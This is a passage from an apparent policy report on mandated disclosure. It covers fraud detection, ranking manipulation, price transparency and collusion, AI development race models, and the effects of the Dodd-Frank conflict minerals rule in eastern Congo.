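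(100 × 1.6) ÷ (100 × 5) = 32 percentage points.

Extra care that costs $100,000 a well only has to lower the chance by 2 percentage points to be worth the money. We therefore expect public pressure to lead companies to take cheap precautions more often than expensive ones.

### Who exposes fraud?

Many professionals read company accounts, but other people often expose fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. According to Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), 64 came to light through the company's own governance. Of the rest, employees exposed 17 percent, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 15 percent, analysts 14 percent, the press and industry regulators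 13 percent each, auditors about 10 percent, the SEC 7 percent and shareholders 3 percent.

Employees and industry regulators did well at detecting fraud partly because they come across evidence in their ordinary work that never appears in published accounts. An analyst has to infer the fraud from falsified figures.

Money also affects whether people expose fraud. A person who brings forward evidence that a company defrauded the US government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such rewards are more likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. Most employees can't expect anything like that, and of those who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their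 jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed.

Journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely than comparable colleagues to get a better job. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who kept quiet. Auditors' share of fraud detections still rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The collapse of Enron's auditor may also explain part of the increase.

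These shares cover only exposed frauds, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden. Some journalists may also have had secret tips from employees, in which case the study understates their role. Still, the study gives a good reason not to rely on expert readers alone, since they may need an insider to tell them that the published figures are false.

### Rankings that reward the wrong thing

[Note: the figures for Columbia's class sizes, credit rating agencies and Indian pollution audits come from memory and need checking at the source.]

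An intermediary that relies on companies' own figures can also spread false ones. According to *Forbes College Rankings Shake-Up*, a blog post by the consultancy Top Tier Admissions, U.S. News removed Columbia University from its college rankings for misrepresenting data. Columbia then reappeared in 18th place, having tied for second the year before. Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, found the error by comparing the university's submissions with other public records. The magazine had published the rankings for decades and had not caught it. Columbia had claimed that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, and later put the figure at about 57 percent.

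A college can also raise its ranking without lying. Opportunity Insights' *How U.S. News College Rankings Promote Economic Inequality on Campus* quotes F. King Alexander, president of Louisiana State University, who said that much of the score rewards colleges for spending the most money on the fewest students, generally those already likely to succeed. Surgeons can similarly improve their death rates by choosing healthier patients, but the college ranking formula openly encourages this kind of selection.

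Anyone who publishes a ranking has to choose what to measure. The Nation (2025) describes a rival list from the Washington Monthly that puts Berea College, where most students pay no tuition, above Harvard. Both lists could be accurate, but they pressure colleges to change in different ways. The publisher's interests may also differ from its readers', because a magazine needs people to buy next year's list, and they would have little reason to buy it if the list never changed.

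Having several rankings doesn't solve the problem if companies can choose which one to show. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2014) examined the websites of 240 business-school programs. Programs that ranked poorly in U.S. News were more likely to display a certification from the Princeton Review. The top schools were the least likely to display their rankings, presumably because they didn't need to, so the absence of a ranking didn't indicate low quality.

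### Who pays for the work?

Good analysis is expensive to produce but nearly free to copy. Suppose a reliable ranking of a state's chemical plants costs $200,000 a year, and each of 500,000 residents would pay $1 for it if there were no other way to get it. The ranking is worth $500,000 to them in total, but each resident is better off letting someone else pay and reading it for free. So the money usually has to come from taxpayers, donors, advertisers or the companies themselves.

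Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and they used to sell the grades to investors. They began charging the borrowers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. People often attribute the change to the photocopier, which let investors share the grades. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that between those dates, Moody's graded the same bonds more generously than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched too, its grades rose and the gap disappeared.

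Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. An official US inquiry later found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, and investors who paid for their own research often made the same mistake. But the agencies had little financial incentive to question their grades.

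Companies can pay for checks on themselves if they don't choose who does them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment that instead assigned auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of plants. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the fee, the random assignment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Groups that rate AI companies also have to decide whose money to accept.

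Even independent groups with secure funding can do little if the data are not comparable. If every company chooses its own measures, a small campaign group can spend its whole budget converting the figures before it can compare companies, and a company that scores badly can plausibly blame the conversion. Setting a standard format in law solves this problem once for everyone, which is a good use of public money even if the government leaves the ranking to others.

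The intermediary also needs to reach people with power over the company, but it doesn't need to reach many of them. Donors and public funders read college rankings, as do applicants, and NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* describes evidence that rankings affect public colleges' funding. A state legislature that reads the rankings can have more influence over a public college than thousands of applicants. Bank regulators have similar power when a bank asks to merge. A campaign group that can get its analysis to those few officials before they decide may not need the public to read it.

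## What does mandated transparency do when only a few firms compete?

Competitors read disclosures too, and in a market with only a few companies they may read them more closely than anyone else. Plant managers who could see their competitors' carbon emissions seem to have cut their own, which helped everyone. But a company that can see its competitors' prices may find it easier to keep its own high, and a company that learns a competitor is close behind in a technology race may skip safety tests to stay ahead.

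### How visible prices help sellers collude

Economists disagree about whether publishing prices makes markets more competitive. *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2007) describes one view that it helps buyers find the cheapest seller and another that it helps sellers coordinate.

Suppose three companies sell the same product, and each earns $100,000 a year when all of them charge a high price. They can keep the price high without having spoken to each other, because each expects that if it cuts its price, the others will notice and start a price war that permanently ends everyone's profits. But until the others notice, a company that cuts its price slightly wins every customer and earns the whole $300,000 a year that the three had shared.

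Suppose also that each company values a dollar next year at 80 cents today. Keeping the price high forever is then worth

$100,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = $100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $500,000.

A firm that cuts its price earns only $300,000 if the others notice after one year, so nobody cuts. If the others take two years to notice, the firm earns $300,000 + $240,000 = $540,000, and collusion breaks down.

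In general, with *n* equal companies, a discount factor *d* per period, and a price cut that the others notice after *T* periods, collusion can hold if

*d*ᵀ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For three companies, the right-hand side is 0.67. With *d* = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.80 when *T* is 1 and 0.64 when *T* is 2, so they could collude if each noticed a price cut after one year, but not if it took two. Two companies could collude even if each took three years to notice (0.51 against 0.50), while six could not even if each noticed after one (0.80 against 0.83). Faster detection therefore matters most when there are few sellers but they can't already see each other's discounts.

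This version assumes that every buyer hears about a price cut. Suppose instead that only half of the other companies' customers do. The company that cuts its price then earns $200,000 a year, which is worth $360,000 over two years, less than the $500,000 from colluding. If a law ensures that all buyers hear about the cut, cutting is worth $540,000 again and prices should fall. But if the same law also lets competitors notice the cut a year sooner, cutting is worth only $300,000 and prices stay high. Whether publication lowers prices therefore depends on whether it informs buyers or sellers more.

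### Concrete, gasoline and groceries

Danish concrete makers used to publish list prices and then give customers secret discounts, typically of more than a quarter. In October 1993 the country's Competition Council decided to publish what 18 plants actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for those grades instead rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, when inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

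The clearest evidence comes from Aarhus, where four plants made nearly all the concrete sold around the city. Mixed concrete keeps for only about two hours, so plants compete only with their neighbors. The Council released its first figures in April 1994, and by July the four plants' prices had risen by 20 to 25 percent. Prices that had varied by up to 30 percent around the average ended up within 2 to 4 percent of it, and the largest discounts disappeared.

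Construction was recovering at the time, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 the industry had used only about 41 percent of its capacity to produce over 50 percent more concrete than in 1994. Wages hardly changed, and cement got cheaper.

The study has no comparison group, and the Council would not share its earlier price data. But prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the Council published prices for only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where many plants may have had no close competitor. We would expect this pattern if publication helped sellers coordinate, because publication should then raise prices most where a few plants compete and all of their prices are public.

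The concrete makers could not easily have set up such a system themselves, because a company that gives secret discounts has a strong reason to hide them from its trade association. The Council collected actual invoices, so its data were reliable. Reliable data make a disclosure rule useful to buyers, but they also made this one useful to sellers. The Council stopped publishing the prices in December 1996. Albaek and colleagues also cite two American studies which found that railroads charged more to carry grain after Congress made them disclose their contract terms.

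Chile made gas stations post their prices on a government website in 2012. The rule was introduced in stages, so Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could compare places that had it with places that did not yet. Stations' margins rose by 9 percent on average. Prices rose by a smaller percentage, because the margin is only part of the price. If a station keeps ten cents of every dollar drivers pay, a 9 percent wider margin adds less than a cent.

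Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, where drivers searched most for cheap gas. Those areas also had higher incomes, so the rule probably cost poorer drivers more. The study's online appendix explains such differences with a model in which, as in the example of three companies, prices depend on how many consumers are informed and how quickly companies notice a competitor's price cut.

Mandated transparency worked better in Israel, where supermarkets had to post the prices of everything in their stores online. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) found that prices fell, mainly at the more expensive chains, and that chains began charging the same prices in all their stores. A 2019 version of the study estimated the drop at 4 to 5 percent.

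Shoppers seldom visited the price-comparison websites. Newspapers and broadcasters used the data to compare chains, and the cheapest chains quoted those comparisons in their advertisements. *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that prices fell less for products that shoppers had probably been comparing already, such as popular items, as we would expect if buyers had learned something new from the data.

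Danish builders could already phone suppliers for quotes, but the suppliers could not see each other's discounts, so sellers probably learned more from publication than buyers did. An Israeli supermarket chain could already send someone to check a competitor's shelves, but few shoppers could compare thousands of prices across several chains. Collusion is also harder on thousands of products than on two grades of concrete. These differences fit the model well, but three markets are too few to test it.

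Hiding prices from some sellers but not others can also hurt buyers. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) examines gas stations after an antitrust settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data on its competitors' prices. Competition became weaker. A company that can't see small price cuts can't respond to them, which can commit it to a high price that the others may then follow.

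### Telling competitors what works

Disclosure can reveal more than prices. For example, company accounts can show competitors which new products make money. A VoxEU column describes how this can discourage innovation. If competitors copy a profitable idea sooner, the company that paid to develop it earns less from it and has less reason to develop the next one.

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) tested how mandatory reporting affects innovation, using the thresholds at which European rules force companies to publish accounts. The rules reduced the number of companies that innovated and the average company's spending on innovation, but not the industry's total spending. Stricter enforcement in Germany had similar effects.

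These findings can all be true if large companies make up for small ones. Suppose nine small companies each spend $1 million on innovation and a large one spends $20 million. If four of the small ones stop and the large one raises its spending to $24 million, the total is still $29 million. But an average that counts each company's percentage change equally falls by

(4 × 100 − 20) ÷ 10 = 38 percent.

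Breuer and colleagues found that other companies, especially large ones, benefited from the published information. According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, small companies in niche markets with few competitors were the most discouraged from innovating. A small company with one product can hardly hide how profitable it is, while a large company's accounts usually combine many products.

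A rule that requires technical details could reveal more to competitors than financial accounts do. Inventors who publish a patent get a temporary right to stop others from copying their inventions, but a disclosure law usually offers companies nothing in return. This is a good argument against making companies publish how their best products work, but a weaker one against making them publish safety methods, because the public benefits when competitors copy those.

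### Why knowing who is ahead can be dangerous

Technical disclosure makes a race closer if it helps a lagging competitor catch up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why this could be dangerous when teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

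Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 0.8, and everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.4 higher. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.4, which is then roughly its payoff from winning. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × *s*. The second team is indifferent when

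*s* − 0.4 = 0.2 × *s*, so *s* = 0.5.

If the leader were any safer, the second team would take fewer safety precautions to overtake it. If the capability gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.125, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 87.5 percent.

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

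| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Companies usually have some idea of their own capability, so a disclosure law would mostly move them from the third column, where teams know only their own capability, to the fourth, where everyone knows both teams' capabilities. This makes the race more dangerous in the first row and safer in the second. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When everyone knows both capabilities, even two strong teams take large risks if they are close in capability.

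The result depends on the assumption that even the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two competing states, a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is about 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. In one simulation with high enmity, publishing capabilities made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning. If small leads matter less than this, corner-cutting gains a state little, and the main effect of publication is to show some states that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile.

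The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile program, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have slowed that race. But the public launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, showed the Americans that they were close behind and led them to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their model, so the examples are not a test of it.

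Both models also leave out agreements. The teams or states choose their safety levels once, without seeing what the others choose, so none of them can respond if a competitor lowers its safety level.

### Why restraint needs visibility

Being able to detect cheating helps sellers keep prices high, and it could also help companies stay safe if they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can develop a technology at any speed while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If either company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each can agree to go no faster than the safety research, and to race if it discovers that the other has broken the agreement.

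New capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them, and they earn profits or create risk only after that. Suppose a month of full-speed development raises a company's own profit by 2 percent and lowers its competitor's by 1 percent. Safety research moves at half that speed, and companies discount future profits by 3 percent a month. For simplicity, suppose the monthly risk of disaster is the same however far capabilities get ahead of safety research.

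With these made-up numbers, restraint fails if that risk is below 0.5 percent, because the gain from racing is too large. Above 1 percent, the companies can sustain restraint however long capabilities stay hidden. In between, restraint can last only if hidden capabilities are discovered soon enough, which means within about 20 months at a risk of 0.7 percent and about 9 months at 0.6 percent. Even then, restraint isn't guaranteed, because if each company expects the other to race, both will.

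Greater visibility can also backfire. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that cannot resume developing a technology once they stop. If they can see each other stop immediately, they stop before the technology becomes too dangerous, but if they find out slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. However, when they only partly trust each other, finding out somewhat sooner can make things worse, because each would rather wait for the other to stop first.

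*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that a pause between countries gets harder to monitor over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarts, the faster it can advance and the less time the other has to respond. Annual reports might be frequent enough at first but not a few years later.

A little evidence about how people behave in such races comes from a laboratory game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' safety choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that visible restraint can encourage more restraint. But players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, so learning that it is behind could make a company less careful. The players were not running companies, however, and a real disaster would be far worse than losing a game.

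*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a lagging competitor agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader reassures it by sharing other discoveries. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the leader's lead. Sharing knowledge under such a pact could therefore reduce the danger, even though unconditional disclosure might make the race closer.

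Companies that agree to slow down may do so partly to protect their profits from new competitors. A competition authority would find it hard to tell how much of the restraint was for safety.

### Capabilities, safety measures and incidents

The two race models that show a danger from transparency involve making capabilities public, so the race models don't justify keeping everything secret. Because frontier AI also has only a few leading companies, publishing exactly how capable each one's unreleased systems are could push close competitors to hurry. But companies also need this information to check whether the others are keeping to an agreed pace. Revealing capabilities is therefore safer when the companies have already agreed to respond by slowing down together than when each decides alone.

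Publishing safety measures carries less of this risk. A company that can see its competitors still run full tests before release has less reason to fear losing ground by doing the same. This only works if the published accounts are true, so someone has to check them. Otherwise, a company could claim to test thoroughly, skip the tests, and still benefit from its competitors' caution. Detailed test results can also reveal capabilities, but a company can usually say which tests it ran and who reviewed them without publishing all the results.

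Incident reports help competitors look for the same fault in their own products, and usually reveal little about which company is ahead. However, they are a poor way to enforce a safety commitment, because a company can break it for years before anything goes wrong. The equivalent in the collusion model is a price cut that competitors don't notice until much later.

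## What did the conflict minerals rule do in eastern Congo?

The conflict minerals disclosure law seems to have hurt miners and their families in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, who neither wrote nor read the disclosures. Much of the harm came before any company had disclosed anything. In the Danish concrete case, by contrast, builders paid more because their suppliers read the published prices.

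### What companies had to report

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act covers tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from Congo and its neighbors. Electronics makers use all four. Armed groups in eastern Congo made money by taxing and extorting the people who mined them, and Barney Frank, who co-sponsored the section, wanted to "cut off funding to people who kill people".

*Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes the steps the rule requires. It is the last in a series of reports that Congress required from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. A company that files with the SEC must first decide whether its products need any of the four minerals. If they do, it must ask where the minerals came from, usually by surveying its suppliers. If it has reason to believe that they came from Congo or a neighboring country, and not from scrap, it must try to trace them and find out whether they benefited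 armed groups. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, and companies have filed under it every year since 2014.

The law doesn't ban anything. A company that finds its purchases supported the conflict has to report it but faces no penalty, according to Kavanagh in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Supporters expected that embarrassment and the choices of customers and investors would lead companies to press their suppliers. Armed groups would then lose income, and the fighting would subside.

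### Why buyers left

Tracing a mineral is expensive because a manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers, and the mines are often remote and dangerous to visit. It was much easier to stop buying from the region, since most of the world's supply came from outside Congo. Parker and Vadheim (2014), in a draft of *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, cite estimates that Congo produced 15 to 20 percent of the world's tantalum, 6 to 8 percent of its tin, 2 to 4 percent of its tungsten and less than 1 percent of its gold.

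Suppose a company buys $10 million of tin a year, 7 percent of it from eastern Congo. If tin from elsewhere costs 5 percent more, replacing the Congolese tin costs

$10 million × 0.07 × 0.05 = $35,000 a year.

If tracing costs $150,000 a year, the company will stop buying from eastern Congo, even if every mine that supplies it is free of armed groups. It will also have less to report, because a company whose minerals come from elsewhere only has to make the first inquiry into their origin.

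Armed groups, including units of the Congolese army, controlled or regularly visited about half of the mines. The other half had an obvious reason to advertise that they were free of armed groups, but small groups of miners digging by hand could not prove it to an electronics company on another continent. This is a case of the unraveling problem in which disclosure is very difficult. But instead of paying an average price to the mines that disclosed nothing, many buyers stopped buying from all of them.

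In April 2011 a coalition of large electronics companies stopped buying tin, tantalum and tungsten from smelters that could not show their minerals had not funded the conflict. Chinese companies kept buying, but at up to 80 percent below world prices. About 710,000 to 860,000 people mined by hand in the five eastern provinces, according to rough estimates from 2007. According to GAO, a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42 to 51 percent.

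The boycott had little effect on gold. Gold is easy to hide and smuggle, and most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the American rule doesn't apply.

### Congo's own mining ban

On September 11, 2010, seven weeks after Dodd-Frank became law, President Joseph Kabila also banned mining by hand in three eastern provinces, saying he wanted to weed out "mafia groups". Official tin exports from North Kivu fell to zero. The ban ended on March 10, 2011, and exporters shipped their stockpiles in the three weeks left before the electronics companies' deadline.

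Parker and Vadheim think the ban was probably a response to the American law. If so, its effects are indirect effects of Section 1502. If Kabila would have acted anyway, studies that measure the law's effects from July 2010 wrongly attribute some of the ban's effects to the law. The ban can't fully explain the low official exports, though, because they stayed low into 2012, long after it had ended.

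Comparing territories could in principle separate the effect of the mining ban from that of the law. The State Department's 2011 map of conflict mines, which guided buyers, included mines in five territories outside the three provinces under the ban. But most studies of violence group all the affected territories together, so they measure the combined effect of the law, the ban and the boycott.

### More violence, and in different places

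Parker and Vadheim offer an explanation of how a boycott could increase violence. An armed group that expects to tax a mine for years has reason to protect the miners from other groups and not to rob them of everything at once. Suppose a militia collects $1,000 a month from a tin mine and values a dollar next month at 95 cents today. The mine is then worth

$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $20,000

to the militia. If looting the village would bring in $12,000 but leave nothing to tax, the militia will stay and keep taxing. If a boycott halves its monthly income, the mine is worth only $10,000, and looting pays better. The militia may also go and fight for a gold mine, whose value has not fallen.

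The published version, by Parker and Vadheim (2017), found that looting of civilians increased and that battles between militias shifted toward gold-mining territories. They compared territories the policies targeted with others in eastern Congo, before and after 2010. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, puts the increases at 143 percent for violence and 291 percent for looting in *Dodd-Frank’s Conflict-Minerals Rule Increases Violence in the Congo*. Percentages like these can be large partly because looting was rare in most months to begin with.

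Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the period to 2015 and used a larger set of mines. They found that in territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44 percent, looting by 51 percent and violence against civilians by 28 percent. Bloem found that the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016.

GAO's own analysis, which runs to 2022, found no sign that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It found that the monthly chance of a violent event rose by 43 to 95 percent in the average affected territory with gold mines. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, put that increase at 69 percent. They are federal researchers who used the same data and nearly the same model as GAO, so their result is not independent confirmation. Each additional gold mine added about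 0.1 percentage points to the monthly chance of violence, or about 5 points in a territory with 50 mines.

GAO also compared each of eight neighboring countries with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the law. Violence in the neighbors changed about as much as in other poor countries, so the law probably had no effect on violence there.

The main weakness of the studies of Congo is how they choose which territories to count as affected by the law. These are mostly places where armed groups were already active, so anything else that made those groups more violent after 2010 could be mistaken for an effect of the law. This is a bigger problem for the longer studies, because new militias emerged after 2017 and the rebel group M23, which Rwanda allegedly backs, returned in 2021. Better record-keeping could also be mistaken for more violence. One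 local monitoring group was the only source for 6 percent of recorded violent events in 2017 and 38 percent in 2018. Rockmore and colleagues got similar results when they left out those events, and also when they ended their analysis in 2016.

We can therefore be fairly confident that violence shifted toward gold mines in the first few years, but less confident that the law was still causing more violence in 2022.

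### Infant deaths

In *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016) studied children's health using a 2013 survey that asked mothers when their children had been born and whether any had died. They compared villages within 20 kilometers of a tin, tantalum or tungsten mine in the targeted zone with two other groups of villages. Those near similar mines outside the zone faced the same world prices, and those inside the zone but far from such mines faced the same regional conflict.

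The law raised deaths before a child's first birthday by an estimated 143 percent, from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. Deaths also rose near mines that armed groups had not controlled, but not near gold mines, where people could still sell what they dug. Mothers near the boycotted mines seem to have obtained fewer health goods such as mosquito nets, which suggests lost income was at least part of the cause.

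Less fighting could in theory have made up for this. But their estimates imply that each violent event near a village added only about 0.74 deaths per 1,000 births, so offsetting the 86 extra deaths would have required

86 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 116

fewer events in a child's first year. Only 29 of the 7,697 infants in the sample lived near that much violence.

The increase in infant deaths is probably real but smaller than 143 percent. Part of the estimated effect comes from a fall in infant deaths in villages near mines outside the zone. Parker and colleagues attribute that fall to high mineral prices, which they think would have reduced deaths inside the zone too. But some tin exports had shifted to Katanga, a province largely outside the zone, so the boycott may have made some of the comparison villages richer. This kind of leakage, in which business rather than harm moves elsewhere, would inflate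 the estimate.

### The case for the rule

In 2013 one supporter of the rule credited the law with helping to cut armed groups' profits from tin, tantalum and tungsten by 65 percent. Supporters also cite a 2014 report that armed groups and the army had left 67 percent of the surveyed mines producing these minerals. The drop in profits is weak evidence of success, because a boycott can reduce armed groups' profits by impoverishing the miners they tax. According to a Cato Institute summary of the research, some armed groups turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil.

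The departure of armed groups is more encouraging, and traceability schemes probably contributed to it. In a typical scheme, inspectors check that a mine is free of armed groups, and agents tag bags of its minerals so that buyers can trace them to the smelter. In a 2017 cable, the State Department credited such schemes with reducing armed groups' presence at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. A 2020 study found that households near participating mines reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel more secure.

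Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) provide the best statistical evidence of a benefit. After companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but it became more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. Rockmore and colleagues object that the data begin in 2010, so the study compares two periods after the law passed.

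That objection is a good one when judging whether Congress should have passed the law, but not when judging what happened once companies began to file. Suppose a tin-mining territory had 10 violent events a year before the law, 14 during the early boycott and 11 after filing began. A study starting in 2014 would correctly find that violence fell, while one starting in 2010 would correctly find that it rose. Using 2010 as its starting point, GAO generally found no reduction in violence around these mines, although violence did fall in the affected territories that had the fewest of them and in those that had the most.

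The schemes also have serious gaps. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used one had tagged minerals from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups. A Belgian research institute visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 35 percent of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and 55 percent of gold mines. The lower rate at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fits the supporters' case, but tin ore is also bulkier and harder to smuggle than gold, which may explain part of the difference.

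### What the filings say

Most companies that try to trace their minerals still can't. In GAO's random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023, 62 percent of the companies that went beyond the first inquiry could not determine whether their minerals came from Congo or its neighbors. The figure for 2015 was 67 percent (GAO 2016). Given a margin of error of up to 10 points, eight years of filings made little difference.

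Only 15 percent of these companies said they could tell whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. Readers looking for a company to avoid would therefore have found none in the sample that admitted to funding a militia, and it is hard to shame a company for not knowing when most of its competitors gave the same answer.

Some of this ignorance is avoidable. Relatively few smelters process these minerals, so auditors can check a large share of the supply by auditing smelters. But smelters treat their sources as commercial secrets, and some audit programs give manufacturers only a risk category or a combined list of countries. Parker and colleagues estimate that the rule had probably cost companies nearly $1 billion by 2016, or roughly $800,000 for each of the approximately 1,200 companies that file. Much of the work of complying consists of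 sending questionnaires to suppliers.

### The label that the court struck down

Congress had wanted readers to have a simpler label, so companies were supposed to describe any product that failed the test as not "found to be 'DRC conflict free'" and post this on their websites. The National Association of Manufacturers sued, and in April 2014 a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The judges left most of the rule in place. They objected to making a company declare its own products morally tainted, which they saw as different from making it report a fact such as where its tin came from.

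Without the label, shoppers lost the part of the rule most like a restaurant grade. The label might not have helped them much, because so many companies couldn't trace their minerals that it would have gone both on products that funded a militia and on products whose makers didn't know whether they did. It would also have given companies another reason to leave Congo.

Enforcement then weakened. SEC staff said in 2014 that companies needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free, and seven companies filed one in 2023. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that left out the tracing step. This guidance doesn't bind the commission, but some companies have taken it to mean that the SEC won't enforce the rule. Filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, though mergers and companies going private explain some of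 the drop. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that companies still had to inquire in good faith and file in 2026, and that the relief on tracing remained in effect.

### A company could only leave

Phone makers had less control over the problem they had to report on than a restaurant has over the cleanliness of its kitchen. They could not drive a militia out of a mine, and most bought too little to make a smelter do much about it. They could buy elsewhere, which made their own supply chains look cleaner whether or not the militia lost anything. Surgeons who turned away the sickest patients improved their published death rates in much the same way.

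The miners had no part in the reporting. The reports' potential readers were investors and shoppers in rich countries, who would never see what happened to a village after its buyers left. The filings did not record lost wages or infant deaths, so a company that stopped buying from a conflict-free mine looked no worse than one that had never bought from Congo.

Some large manufacturers kept sourcing from the region and used their buying power to make suppliers cooperate, but the rule required them to trace and report more than the companies that left. Congress could have made leaving less attractive by delaying the rule until traceability schemes were running, or by asking companies how much they bought from approved mines in the region.

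## Are disclosure mandates adopted in place of stronger rules?

Congress could have banned imports of minerals that funded Congolese militias, but it required companies to file reports instead. Critics suspect lawmakers often choose disclosure because it is easy to pass, and then feel less need to do anything stronger. Supporters reply that disclosure is often the most lawmakers will accept, and that it makes a stronger law easier to pass later. This dispute matters for AI because California and New York passed disclosure laws after dropping stronger proposals.

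[Note: the details of the federal laws of 1933–35, 1990 and 1996, of New York's original bill and its fines, and of the carbon tax experiments come from memory and need checking at the source, as does the 2028 start date for Illinois's audits.]

### Is disclosure the easy choice?

Critics start by claiming that disclosure costs the state little, leaves companies free to do as they choose, offends few people and lets politicians show that they have acted.

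Disclosure is cheap mainly when nobody checks the reports. The FDA saved money by not reading most reports of injuries from medical devices. American unions have had to publish their finances since 1959, but federal auditors estimated in 2000 that a quarter of them failed to file on time each year (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002, *The Political Economy of Transparency*).

Companies often fight disclosure mandates, even though disclosure leaves them free to act as they choose. The law that made banks publish their mortgage lending passed the Senate by only 47 votes to 45. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and called for hospitals to disclose serious ones. Within two weeks, half the public had heard of the report, and members of Congress introduced at least seven bills. Doctors' and hospitals' associations opposed naming individual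 hospitals, and no federal disclosure law had passed by 2002.

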